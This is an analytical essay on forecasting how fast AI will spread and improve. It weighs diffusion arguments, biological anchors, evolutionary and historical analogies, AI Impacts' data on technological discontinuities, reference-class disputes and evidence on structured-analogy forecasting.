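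Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so improving the system will not remove them. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite obvious drawbacks. The delay has more to do with institutions than with a shortage of engineers. Radiology may be similar. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Official projections still show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan says this does not seem to be because radiologists do anything in particular better than AI.

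These examples show that institutions can block a capable technology for a long time, but not that this is the usual reason for delay. Reorganising a firm takes a lot of ordinary work, such as finding out how each department operates, replacing software, moving records and training staff, and AI can do a growing share of it. The firm also needs consent from managers, regulators and customers, which AI can request but can't give on their behalf.

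Suppose a changeover takes ten years, six of them spent on work and four waiting for decisions. If AI made the work ten times as fast, the changeover would take 4.6 years. It would still take close to ten years only if nearly all of the original time had been spent waiting for decisions.

In David's history, most owners were free to electrify but chose not to because replacing a working factory cost more than it would gain them. That calculation changes when a technology gets better or cheaper, and owners moved faster once the price of power fell. According to the guide, improvements in capability will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. This is plausible for air traffic control, but the dynamo is a poor example of it. If AI greatly reduces the cost of changing over, or greatly increases the reward, firms have good reason to act sooner than factory owners did.

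New firms may not need to reorganise. In the 1920s, much of the gain from electricity came from factories designed for it from the start. If firms built around AI had 1 percent of an industry's sales and the ratio of their sales to everyone else's doubled each year, they would have more than half of the industry within seven years. If the ratio doubled every three years, it would take about 20 years. New firms can enter software more easily than hospitals or aviation, where they need licences and a safety record.

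People still do much of the work of installing AI. The guide reports that OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they help farmers get pesticide recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a sign that AI companies have begun to accept the need for slow, practical work on adoption. AI agents may eventually do this work too, and if each customer came to need fewer engineers, that would be direct evidence that AI was starting to install itself.

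Agents are already much better at building new systems than at replacing old ones. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the instructions were many thousands of lines long, that Google did not make clear how much people intervened, and that simple operating systems are a common student project. They still count the result as part of the growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. But these agents started from scratch, whereas an agent replacing a bank's old payment system has to understand decades of undocumented decisions and keep payments running while it works.

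Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, but they concede in the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens.

People who defend historical comparisons often complain that "but AI is different" can be used to dismiss any precedent. Someone can always imagine an AI capable enough to overcome a given obstacle, and evidence about present systems can't refute a claim about a future one. The complaint is fair when nobody explains the difference, but it is much weaker when someone identifies what delayed electricity and gives a reason why AI would avoid the same obstacle. Past adoption is a reasonable guide to how quickly firms take up a new tool, but it can't settle whether AI will be able to do all mental work, because neither electricity nor the internet had a comparable ability.

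Narayanan and Kapoor also protect their view from some evidence. They write that a disappointing model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that a breakthrough should not make anyone more skeptical of it, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. This is consistent, but it means that adoption figures test their theory and the proofs of 2026 do not, particularly figures that show how long firms take to change over when AI does most of the work.

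### People who need not wait

The AI Futures Project also objects that the boldest users, rather than the average firm, will determine how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor had reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cited a hospital tool for detecting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases. The AI Futures Project replies that such tools needed approval and investment from cautious institutions, while doctors and lawyers can open a chatbot without asking anyone. A chatbot also fits easily into existing work because people can consult it much as they would an assistant.

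That explains well why access has spread so fast. It is less convincing about the reorganisation of work, since a doctor who privately checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT has not changed how the hospital runs.

The more important claim is that if AI speeds up AI research, progress could accelerate inside a few companies while the rest of the economy hardly changes. AI laboratories face little regulation, know the technology well and can use a new model before anyone else. Electricity had no equivalent, because electrifying a factory did not itself produce better electrical technology. But the laboratories still depend on the outside world for chips, power and revenue, and in 2026 their agents were much better at carrying out research tasks than at inventing new methods.

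A laboratory that built a far more capable AI would still have to get it into use. The AI Futures Project expects such an AI to overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. But officials could approve something useful without acting against their interests, so this disagreement does not settle how quickly they would approve it.

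Governments and armed forces may also adopt AI early. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also cites contracts worth $800 million between the US Defense Department and four AI companies. Frequent use by staff does not prove that a ministry or a hospital has reorganised its work around AI. But military rivalry gives governments a strong reason to accept risks that a hospital would not.

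Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026 that slow diffusion offers the least protection against deliberate misuse. A criminal who uses AI to break into a computer network does not have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about misuse therefore depends on whether defenders can strengthen their systems faster than attackers can exploit them, and the history of the dynamo has no bearing on that.

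## Brains, evolution and past technological jumps

Unlike electricity, the human brain can do all mental work, so some forecasters base their analogies on it or on the evolution that produced it. They use biology to estimate how much computation AI will need. They also use it as a precedent for a sudden jump in ability, because our ancestors went from apes to engineers quickly by evolutionary standards. The history of technology provides another way to check how common sudden jumps are.

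### From brains to a date

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to date transformative AI by estimating how much computation it would take to train, and when a developer could afford that much. Her method, *biological anchors*, has four steps:

1. Use biology to guess how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020.
2. Lower that figure each year to allow for better algorithms.
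3. Project how much computation a developer could buy, from trends in spending and chip prices.
4. Find the year in which the amount a developer can buy exceeds the amount needed.

Cotra repeated this for several guesses, called anchors, and took a weighted average. The main ones start from the computing power of a human brain and differ in how far ahead the AI has to plan, from seconds to years. The most extreme anchor is the total computation in every animal brain in evolutionary history, most of it in tiny worms called nematodes, which comes to more than 10^40 operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations.

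The report gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's explainer *Biological Anchors* (2022).

A simplified example shows that the growth rate of *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, matters much more than a precise figure for the brain. Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as GPT-3. At the growth rate Cotra expected, about 3.6-fold a year, that takes 22 years, so the AI arrives around 2042. If the trillionfold figure, which is based on the brain, is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by less than two years. But if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the AI arrives around 2032.

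### What the 2026 look-back found

The report went wrong on the growth rate. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander draws on a report card by John Crox to compare the report's inputs with later estimates from Epoch AI. The table's forecast for computing power follows from the other two forecasts.

| Yearly growth | Cotra's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
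| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra anticipated most of the boom in data centres but underestimated algorithmic progress, which accounts for about three-quarters of the error in forecast effective compute growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. Because the error compounds, effective compute grows 600-fold over five years at the expected rate and 140,000-fold at the actual one.

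Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown of AlexNet, the image-recognition system that began the deep learning boom in 2012. By 2019, researchers could match its performance with one forty-fourth of the computation. The computation required had halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency rose 68 percent a year. Cotra cut this to about 30 percent because she thought progress might be slower on something as broad as transformative AI than on a simple benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where many easy gains remain, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

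*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* provides some support for the corrected figure. It lists three estimates of the gain for language models, all roughly three- to fourfold a year.

Crox also put Epoch's figures into Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research. The new figures moved Davidson's median from 2043 to 2030. Alexander counts this in the method's favour because 2030 is close to what many forecasters now expect. But those forecasters have watched the same trends, so their agreement is not an independent test. Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody yet knows whether the corrected model is right.

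The report was also too confident. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety at Apollo Research, objected that it treated algorithmic efficiency and similar quantities as single values instead of ranges. In the simplified example, raising algorithmic progress alone from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year brings the date forward by more than eight years. Using a range for that input would have made early dates look much more likely.

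### Whether machines compute as brains do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about advanced AI, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), arguing that brains and machines use computation too differently for one to serve as a measure of the other. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. We can see that this would be absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thinks comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how either one uses it.

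He notes that a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain relies on huge numbers of neurons working at once, whereas a chip can do billions of steps one after another. A fast chip can imitate parallel work by doing the steps in turn, but slow parts working in parallel generally can't imitate a long sequence of steps. Some tasks that take a brain a great deal of computation may therefore take a machine very little.

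The roboticist Hans Moravec had already tried the method in 1988. He estimated that a brain performs 10^13 operations a second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and AI to match people, around 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec's accurate hardware forecast was little help in predicting when human-level AI would arrive, because that also depends on how much researchers know about building minds and how much computation that knowledge saves.

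Cotra improved on Moravec by counting the computation needed to train an AI as well as to run it. But her link between brains and machines was still loose. She estimated that machines were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on reader David Schneider-Joseph's objection that this figure came from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later, however much AI methods had changed.

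Defenders of the report reply that it sets a soft upper limit on the date rather than pinpointing it. If a developer could afford to train transformative AI by brute force in 2052, somebody will probably have done so by that year or found a cheaper method. On this reading, the argument does not require machines to work like brains, because a better design would only make transformative AI arrive sooner.

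This answers the 20-watt comparison well, provided that the brute-force method would work at all. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and suspected that the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Models of the same broad family have since improved much further, though with new training methods as well as more computation. The defence also makes the report less useful, because an upper limit of 2052 is compatible with both 2030 and 2045 and so gives no reason to doubt an early date. Cotra herself treated the median as a rough central estimate, after weighing reasons it might be too late or too early. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040.

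Yudkowsky expected new methods to overtake the forecast, and Alexander and his critics disagree about whether they have. Alexander attributes most progress since 2020 to more computation. He thinks the biggest change of method, letting models reason at length before answering, is too small to count as a new paradigm. The reply *contra alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) argues that this is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. It cites an estimate that GPT-5 took only about 2.5 times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about 100 times as much as the one before. Cotra's model could count gains from new methods only as better algorithms, the input she had researched least.

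The reply also criticizes the averaging. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so removing them barely changes the result. But if a method produces an estimate based mostly on worms, offsetting it with another bad estimate does not make the remaining estimates more trustworthy.

The reply concludes that Yudkowsky was the better forecaster. That is hard to judge because he gave few numbers. In 1999 he named 2020 as the most realistic date, and he later offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

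### From apes to humans

The step from apes to humans bears on how abruptly AI might improve, whatever the date. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes the usual argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Our ape-like ancestors were no more capable than chimpanzees.
2. In a short time by evolutionary standards, their descendants developed language, art and science and came to dominate the world.
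3. So a fairly small change in a brain can produce an enormous change in ability.
4. AI may therefore go from weak to extremely powerful just as suddenly.

The human and chimpanzee lines separated perhaps seven million years ago, which is little more than 1 percent of the time since the first animals with brains appeared.

In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for technological ability. It favours traits that help animals survive and reproduce, and until recently these had little to do with building machines. Chimpanzees are poor engineers because they were never selected for engineering, so they are not evidence that such selection failed until humans appeared. People are also better than chimpanzees at the things chimpanzees evolved to do, but by a much smaller margin.

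AI companies, by contrast, select for useful work from the beginning and compete for customers, so they would build and sell moderately useful systems long before they could build one as capable as a person. If so, the usefulness of AI should rise more smoothly than our ancestors' technological ability did.

One objection is that intelligence has greatly helped humans reproduce, so evolution, which always selects for reproductive success, should have been selecting for it all along. Christiano answers that evolution cannot look ahead. A mutation spreads only if it helps the individuals who carry it, even if its greatest benefits would come to whole groups many generations later. A company, by contrast, can invest in an ability years before it becomes profitable.

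Another objection is that a competitive industry might still overlook a simple but powerful change. A comment in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* points out that simple changes probably made chimpanzee-like animals much better at accumulating culture, since humans evolved. AI developers search deliberately, so they should miss fewer such changes than evolution did. But biologists also search deliberately, and they were slow to see the potential of CRISPR.

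Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, answers a different version of the analogy, in which evolution slowly built brains that could learn far faster than evolution could improve them. AI training, on this view, will likewise produce systems that learn far faster than training can improve them. Pope argues that human abilities began to grow rapidly because people started passing on what they had learned, so each generation no longer had to start almost from nothing. AI developers already keep and reuse what earlier models have learned. If Pope is right, AI has no comparable barrier left to overcome.

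Christiano and Pope give good reasons not to treat human evolution as a precedent for AI, but these reasons are not evidence that AI will improve smoothly. Smooth improvement could also be fast. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which criticises Christiano's argument, notes that even the continuous takeoff he describes is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

He calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Suppose AI output adds to human output, which stays fixed, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles in a single year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, which raises the total from twice human output to four times. In the four years before that, AI output grew from almost nothing to match human output, so the economy almost doubled. With a little ordinary growth in human output,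 it would have fully doubled, and the takeoff would count as slow.

If AI output grew fivefold a year, the economy's one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only a third as much as people. The economy would have grown by a third in the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast. Christiano first gave a fast takeoff a 30 percent chance and later raised this to 40 to 50 percent, according to *a slow takeoff might still look fast*.

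### Measuring a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts looked for evidence in the history of technology. It searched for *discontinuities*, which are sudden jumps in a measure of technology, and expressed each one in years of earlier progress. In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the calculation amounts to this:

size of jump = (progress since the last record ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

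Superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance, are a good example of a technological jump. They work only at very low temperatures, so researchers look for materials that work at higher ones. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin (K) a year and stood at 35 K in 1986. In 1987 a new ceramic reached 93 K. The 58 K gain equalled about 141 years of progress at the earlier rate (58 ÷ 0.41) but took one year, putting the record about 140 years ahead of the trend.

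The record then rose by an average of 5.7 K a year. At that pace, 58 K is about ten years of progress, so the discovery looks much less remarkable when compared with the later trend.

The assumed shape of the earlier trend can matter even more. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Measured against an exponential trend in ship size, it was about 400 years early. But the largest Royal Navy ships had been growing along a curve closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbolic growth did not continue, and by many measures nobody built a bigger ship for another forty years.

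*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its earlier trend. The jump sizes in the table come mostly from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
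| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
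| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

### Why some measures jump

Several of these jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, not much faster than an ocean liner. Aeroplanes got faster every year, but none could set the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When two pilots did this in 1919, sixteen years of gains in speed showed up in the record at once. Someone who followed both range and speed could have seen the jump coming. AI could jump in the same way if it improves steadily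 at each part of a job but can replace a worker only when it can do every part.

An advance may also count as a jump only on a narrow measure. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

Nuclear weapons made one of the largest jumps in the table. In 1940 no explosive was twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. But AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800 to make per ton of TNT equivalent, compared with about $10,500 for a ton of actual TNT. Including the cost of the Manhattan Project raises the average for the nine bombs built by 1946 to $111,000 per ton. These estimates are rough, but they show no sudden drop in the cost of explosive power.

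This fits Christiano's view that competition makes progress smoother. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that when people care most about a measure, they look hard for improvements and find plenty of small ones. The group's summary by type of measure supports this. Jumps of a century or more occurred in 11 of 16 trends in product features, such as ship size, but in none of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job. But six is a small sample, and the smooth start in the cost of nuclear weapons did not last. According to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, by 1950 they cost about a tenth as much as firebombing per person they could kill.

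*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) explains that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons are often thinking of a pile of nuclear fuel, which goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as someone adds material. This is an argument about AI that improves itself past a critical point. The 4,500-fold gain in explosive power does not support it, because that gain came mainly from nuclear reactions releasing much more energy than chemical ones.

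AI Impacts examined only two trends in AI itself. The rating of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, but that trend was based on two years of earlier competition results, too few to show what was normal.

### What the count can support

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one clear jump of a century or more. This share can't be generalized to all technologies, because AI Impacts favored cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and cases with data that were easy to find. It had gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs.

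Such a search could make jumps seem far more common than they are. Suppose there were 1,000 measurable trends and only 12 had jumped. If volunteers were good at remembering dramatic cases, all 12 might be among the 38 trends that researchers examined. Jumps would then appear in 32 percent of the trends studied, although only 1.2 percent of all trends had jumped. AI Impacts acknowledges this problem and calls its figures a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The figures could also be too low, because researchers covered only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps.

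Even without this bias, a forecaster would have to choose between very different rates. Large, clear jumps occurred in about 0.1 percent of the years in an average trend, which implies about a 1 percent chance in any decade, but they produced about 14 percent of all progress. The yearly rate includes many centuries in which hardly anything changed, so it is a poor guide to a field advancing as fast as AI. The share of progress is more relevant to whether AI will reach human level in a jump, but it comes from the same selected cases and depends just as much on what people choose to measure.

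The study is better evidence that jumps are possible. It found examples in construction, transport, weapons and physics, which show that technology sometimes leaps ahead by a century. Grace found large jumps more common than she had expected, though still not very common.

Grace also noticed that jumps often come with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a sudden advance would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, as happened with superconductors, rather than a return to the old trend.

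## Choosing comparable cases, and whether analogies predict well

AI Impacts found a large jump in 12 of 38 trends, but a different choice of trends would have given a different rate. Any forecast from past cases has this difficulty, which philosophers call the *reference class problem*. An event belongs to many classes, which can give different forecasts. A 60-year-old who smokes and runs marathons, for example, has one life expectancy as a smoker and another as a runner. An insurer with enough customers can look up how long people who do both live, but forecasters can't do the same for AI, because any class narrow enough to fit it closely has hardly any members.

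Forecasters have compared AI with at least four classes:

| Class | Past members | What happened | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New software | Thousands, such as spreadsheets and web browsers | People took up the successful ones within years, and economic growth hardly changed | Fast adoption, ordinary growth |
| General-purpose technologies | A handful, such as steam and electricity | Large productivity gains took decades | Large gains, but only after decades |
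| Growth transitions | Two, farming and industry | Growth became roughly 50 to 250 times as fast | An economy that doubles in weeks or months |
| New intelligent species | One, humans | Humans came to dominate other animals | People no longer control the pace of change |

The most dramatic forecasts come from the reference classes with the fewest cases, which is a reason to be less confident in them. But it is a weak reason to treat AI as ordinary software, since programs like spreadsheets could not do research or manage a firm.

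AI can fit several reference classes, so showing that it fits one does not settle which to use. It is software, it is useful in most industries, and it might bring about a growth transition. Better data on electrification would improve forecasts for anything that resembles electricity in the relevant ways, but would not show whether AI does. To choose a class, a forecaster has to know what caused the outcome in each one and whether the same cause applies to AI.

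### Reference class tennis

In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2005) argued that no past situation is similar enough to AI to permit an outside view, and that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the answer ought to be. Robin Hanson (2005), replying in the same exchange, suggested a reference class that AI does fit: events that someone predicted while insisting that nothing similar had ever happened. This is a clever answer because claims of uniqueness are common. But the class would include the physicists who expected an atomic bomb before anyone had built one, as well as many people whose predictions failed, so its success rate depends on who decides which predictions count.

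Yudkowsky developed the objection in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. He accepts that people often forecast better when they ignore the details of their plans. In one experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. But Yudkowsky rejects the broader lesson that forecasters should stop listening to other arguments once they have found a reference class.

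The method works for homework because a student's next assignment resembles the earlier ones about as closely as those resemble one another. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel after drawing many. Hanson's growth modes are few and very different from one another, and AI may differ from all of them just as much. Success in forecasting shopping and homework is therefore no evidence that the method works on AI.

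Yudkowsky calls the dispute over which past cases to compare AI with "reference class tennis". One participant on LessWrong dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion because it resembles earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had supposedly come true. Hanson grouped AI with farming and industry, and forecast an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that, if he had to choose, he would group AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will be far too cautious. Whatever happens, one of the three can claim afterwards to have chosen the right cases.

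He prefers to reason from causes, even if this gives only weak and vague predictions. That avoids false precision, but no particular date can prove wrong a forecast that AI will "eventually" improve itself very fast. Critics asked for evidence that such reasoning does better than chance. Hanson also objected that he had offered many arguments besides the growth modes, and that inside and outside views differ only in degree. An outside view relies on visible features already known to help with prediction, while an inside view relies on longer chains of inference about hidden causes. He wanted to see the track record of forecasts that use ideas such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement". The request is fair, but growth modes don't have much of a record either, and the simplest way of dating the next mode has already failed.

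### What people mean by "outside view"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, once urged people to use the outside view more, but in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) he recommends dropping the term. He had heard people apply it to trend extrapolation, expert surveys, averages of several methods, corrections for bias and the feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction. By his estimate, only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. People had called Cotra's biological anchors both an outside view and an inside view.

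Forecasting research supports the use of reference classes with many similar members. Kokotajlo's main worry is that someone who says "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" may sound as if they have that research behind them when they are only reporting an intuition. He also quotes a claim that forecasters must rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff. He calls this backwards, since the method would work much better if there had been many takeoffs. He describes an analogy as a reference class held to lower standards, with fewer cases and weaker similarities, and would rather people used the word "analogy" when it applies.

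Some readers defended the term. One reviewer argued that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "capitalism", and that asking what someone means is enough. Another found it helpful to distinguish reasoning based on patterns from reasoning based on mechanisms, without treating either as more scientific. Kokotajlo stood by his advice but called the milder version sensible.

Kahneman's textbook team would have made a much better forecast by asking how long other teams had taken. Forecasters can use the same method for parts of an AI forecast. Many organisations have replaced their software or sought approval for a medical device, for example, and researchers can measure how long it took. Forecasters can estimate delays from those records and still use causal reasoning to judge whether AI will shorten them. But they can't date the whole transformation this way, because there is no large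 class of past AI transformations to compare it with.

### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued in 2024 that most analogies used in debates about AI risk mislead people. He says people mistake analogies for arguments and form a detailed picture of future AI that no evidence supports. He does not object to using an analogy to explain an unfamiliar idea.

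Barnett also thinks people choose analogies selectively. Cotra, for example, had relayed a comparison between developing AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asks why the animal should be a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a friendly-looking creature can turn out to be dangerous, but it gives no reason to think that AI probably will. A retriever would suggest the opposite with just as little evidence.

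Barnett recommends arguing directly about how AI systems work. When people use analogies as evidence, he wants them to search deliberately for all the relevant cases, including those that suggest the wrong answer.

Critics replied that no one can avoid comparisons, and that explicit ones are the easiest to challenge. Barnett had written in the same essay that he expected AIs to be "born directly into our society" to fill "human-shaped holes". One critic said this wording makes readers think of children, which makes AI seem safe without anyone having to defend the comparison. Barnett answered that he had clearly labelled the passage as a picture, not an argument. Another critic observed that even a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends" assumes the future will resemble the recent past.

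The critics are right that an explicit comparison is easier to examine than loaded wording. But others can test it only if its author says which cause is supposed to carry over, and someone who calls AI the new electricity has named only the source case.

Barnett was writing mostly about how AI will behave, but selective comparison also affects forecasts of its pace. Someone who expects slow change can cite the four decades that factories took to electrify and omit the much faster spread of mobile phones, while a forecast of fast change can rest on the growth that followed the Industrial Revolution without mentioning how long it took to arrive. One commenter usefully suggested presenting a rival analogy alongside one's own and explaining why the rival fits less well.

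### Testing a structured procedure

Forecasting researchers have tested whether a more systematic use of analogies improves predictions. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, divide the work into four steps:

1. Experts list as many cases similar to the target as they can.
2. They rate how similar each case is.
3. They match the outcome of each case with one of the possible outcomes of the target.
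4. An administrator derives a forecast from the ratings and matches.

Because the administrator makes the final forecast, an expert who has recalled several cases can't simply ignore them and go with a hunch.

Green and Armstrong tried this on eight conflicts, including a nurses' strike, a hostile takeover attempt and a disguised version of a 1970s border dispute between Iraq and Syria. Participants chose from a short list of decisions the parties might have made. The table combines their results with the figures for students and for chance from INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007), which reports a companion study of unaided judgement.

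| Source of forecast | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Students, unaided | 29% |
| Experts, unaided | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Experts with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Unaided experts beat chance by only 4 percentage points, while those who used the procedure beat it by 18. More confident forecasts were not more accurate. Unaided experts were right 28 percent of the time when they were very sure of their forecasts and 41 percent of the time when they were less sure.

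The 60 percent figure needs more caution because experts were not randomly assigned to know several analogies. Some conflicts probably have more precedents than others, and those may be easier to predict by any method. General experience is a less likely explanation, since unaided experts with less than five years of experience were right 36 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for those with more.

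The benefit was much smaller in a later test on events with few precedents. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked experts to predict the results of two new government schemes in an EU country, one subsidising laptops for students and the other teaching parents about internet safety. Twenty experts used a simplified procedure in which they recalled and rated analogies but made the final forecasts themselves. They recalled about one analogy each and were only 8.4 percent more accurate than unaided experts.

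A group of five did much better, improving accuracy by 54.4 percent, after its members recalled analogies separately and then pooled them in discussion. This was only one group, so the result could be luck, and Green and Armstrong had found that collaboration did not help. Still, people who know different precedents may gain from sharing them.

AI has even fewer close precedents than a laptop subsidy. Strikes and takeovers happen every year, so experts on those conflicts could draw on cases they had worked on themselves, and the best result depended on that direct experience. Nobody alive has direct experience of the Industrial Revolution, so AI forecasters can't meet the same condition. Asking more experts would not add much either, because most would list the same few revolutions and technologies. The possible outcomes are also less clear, since AI forecasters have to predict a date or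 a growth rate rather than pick from a short list of decisions. Alghassab, Nikolopoulos and colleagues (2019) applied the method to long-term economic forecasts in *Long-Term Economic Forecasting with Structured Analogies and Interaction Groups*, but they aimed to show its potential rather than measure its accuracy.

### A worked example with four cases

Suppose a forecaster asks whether the world economy will grow at least ten times as fast as it does now, doubling in under two years, once AI has spread through it. The forecaster takes one case from each of the four classes and rates, out of ten, how far AI shares the cause of what happened in that case. The ratings are illustrative.

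The speed-ups come from Hanson's growth modes but use the slightly different doubling times that Yudkowsky quotes, such as 860 years for farming and 15 years for industry.

| Source case | Growth at least ten times as fast? | Likely cause of the outcome | Rating | Share for "yes" without this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of humans | Yes, 148 times | A new kind of mind passed on what it learned | 3 | 33% |
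| Industrial Revolution | Yes, 57 times | Machines and new methods of invention eased old limits on output | 5 | 23% |
| Electricity | No | Firms had to reorganise, and people still did the mental work | 6 | 67% |
| Internet | No | Information moved faster, but people still had to act on it | 4 | 57% |

The two cases with a large speed-up have 8 of the 18 points, so the forecaster puts "yes" at 44 percent. Leaving out electricity raises the figure to 67 percent, and leaving out the Industrial Revolution instead lowers it to 23 percent.

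A forecaster can easily find a respectable reason to drop or add a case. The rise of humans, for example, may not belong on the list, because growth in brain size is not growth in output. If the forecaster counts personal computers separately from the internet and gives them a rating of 4, "yes" falls from 44 to 36 percent without any new evidence about AI.

The ratings matter even more than the list. A forecaster who becomes convinced that AI will do nearly all mental work should give much less weight to electricity and the internet, because people still had to do the mental work with both. Ratings of 6, 7, 2 and 1, in the order of the table, put "yes" at 81 percent. Someone who expects people to remain a bottleneck might choose 1, 2, 7 and 6, which puts "yes" at 19 percent.

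The answer therefore depends mostly on a judgement about how much human work AI can take over, and the slow and fast growth models differ on the same point. Two people can use the procedure to discover that they disagree about this, but they have to make the judgement themselves. The procedure also gives no date, because the question assumes that AI has already spread.

### How base-rate forecasters have done on AI

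Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, are known for starting from *base rates*, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. The accuracy of their AI forecasts is therefore some evidence of how well this approach works for AI, although tournament organisers score forecasters rather than their methods.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about risks to humanity and related trends. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results of the first 38 questions to resolve. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

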